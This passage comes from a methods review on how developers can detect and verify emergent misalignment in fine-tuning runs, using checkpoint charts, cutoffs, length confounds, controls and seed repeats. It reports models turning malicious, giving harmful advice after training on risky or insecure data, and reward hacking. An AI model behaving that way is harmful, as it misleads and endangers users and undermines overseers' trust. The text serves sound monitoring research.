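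Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, applied this measure to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model while training it on risky financial advice. They partly reproduced the earlier result, finding a spike near step 200. The spike did not recur when they trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again. They also report that the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. That comparison is weak, because the spike came from the rank-1 adapter and the answers came from a model with a much larger adapter.

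The sharp turn may therefore be real in the minimal setup, but it is not yet a reliable alarm. The cosine can also rise from −1 toward 0 without the model taking a new direction. This happens when random updates replace steady progress, which makes the movements before and after step *t* nearly perpendicular.

How abrupt a change in behavior looks depends partly on checkpoint spacing. In the strong medical run by Park and colleagues, malice rose to 47 points within about three checkpoints of its onset. Testing every 20 steps would have shown a single jump. Any of the charts described earlier would detect a rise this large, so closer checkpoints would help more than a better chart.

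Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found evidence of a gradual relationship in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where misalignment usually increased logarithmically as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell. Their main example plots final losses, so it provides little evidence about timing within a run. If the relationship also holds within a run, a rapid early fall in loss would make misalignment look sudden when plotted against training steps. The insecure-code runs in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* don't fit this pattern, since their alignment scores had almost no correlation with task progress (0.07 on average). The type of training data probably explains some of the disagreement.

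A cutoff can make a gradual change look abrupt. Many studies count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100. In a constructed example, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their mean falls steadily from 80 to 20 over ten checkpoints. The share of answers below the cutoff is 2% halfway through the decline, 21% two checkpoints later and 84% at the end. Plotting the mean score next to the share of misaligned answers would show the earlier decline.

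Averaging over runs can make a sudden change look gradual. If five runs each jump from 0% to 100% hacking at different training steps, their average rises in five increments of 20 percentage points. An analyst should plot each run separately or align the runs at the step where each one starts hacking before averaging them.

### A recovery that depended on answer length

Rao and colleagues also tested how easily a model recovers by training it on risky advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In the second phase, 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of the misaligned answers, and the third phase did not bring them back. On a chart, this would look like an abrupt and permanent recovery.

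Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the third phase made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the apparent rapid recovery also largely disappeared, but their detailed results mainly show that the recovery was no longer permanent.

The researchers matched the training answers for length, but not the test answers. Their result therefore shows that the length of the training examples affected what the model learned, not that the judge preferred long answers.

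A developer can use the stored answers to check whether a rise in the flagged rate comes from longer answers. Suppose a judge flags 5% of short answers and 15% of long ones at every checkpoint. If the share of long answers grows from 20% to 70%, the overall rate rises from 7% to 12% even though the rate for each length stays the same. Applying the later checkpoint's rates to the original mix of lengths gives 7% again, so length accounts for the whole rise. But this adjustment can hide a real change if the answers are longer because the model has started adding harmful suggestions.

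### Checks after an alarm

The developer should begin with checks that require no further training, such as reading a sample of the flagged answers, comparing answer lengths and formats, and rescoring both checkpoints with a second judge. The developer should also check coherence separately, because a judge may give garbled answers high misalignment scores. In the medical runs by Park and colleagues, coherence fell by 25% on the prompts that tested for malice. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it also scored above 50 for coherence. A developer who uses such a filter should report how many answers it excludes. If 30 of 100 answers are misaligned and 25 others are incoherent, the misalignment rate is 30% of all answers but 40% of the coherent ones.

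Testing with new prompts shows whether the change extends beyond the questions that triggered the alarm. Betley and colleagues, who first described emergent misalignment in 2025, found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected for interesting answers, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The new prompts should keep the original format at first, because format can also affect the rate. When Zhang and colleagues asked their standard questions in several formats, the plain version almost always produced the most misalignment.

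More answers per question help too. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment. The largest advantage they found shrank steadily as they collected more answers, which suggests that much of it was noise.

A second measure can support the first only if the suspected disposition should affect both. Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, even though their models gave harmful answers to harmless questions. In the insecure-code experiments, alignment or truthfulness declined in 15 runs, but both declined in only five of them. If two measures disagree, the change may still be real but narrower than suspected.

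A matched control, like Kaplan's version trained only on correct advice, shows how much of a change comes from fine-tuning in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also compares GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code with GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code. The alignment score fell from 91.8% to 77.0% after insecure code but only to 90.4% after secure code, so fine-tuning in general explains little of the drop. On TruthfulQA, insecure code lowered the score by 12 points while secure code raised it by 7.5, so the effect looks larger when measured against the control, at 19.5 points. However, a control rules out only the factors it matches, and the long safe answers in Rao and colleagues' first experiment show how easily an unmatched difference can remain.

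Repeating a run with a different seed shows whether the same training produces the change again. Qwen3-235B's last safe step was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other, so the onset in one run is a rough guide to the onset in the next. Testing one run more thoroughly can't reveal this variation, so Jose and Stastny also compared whole runs. Four runs that began with extra training on documents presenting hacking as acceptable had final misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, and five ordinary hacking runs had scores of 0.25 to 0.36. If the extra training had no effect, the chance that all four would score above all five would be 1 in 126, or 0.8%.

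Most developers can't repeat a large run from the beginning, but they can restart from the last checkpoint before the change and train two short branches. One uses the same data in a different order, and the other replaces the suspect data with a harmless version of the same length and format. If the change returns only in the branch with the suspect data, that data is the likely cause. If it returns in both, the developer should look for the cause elsewhere in the training or in the test itself.
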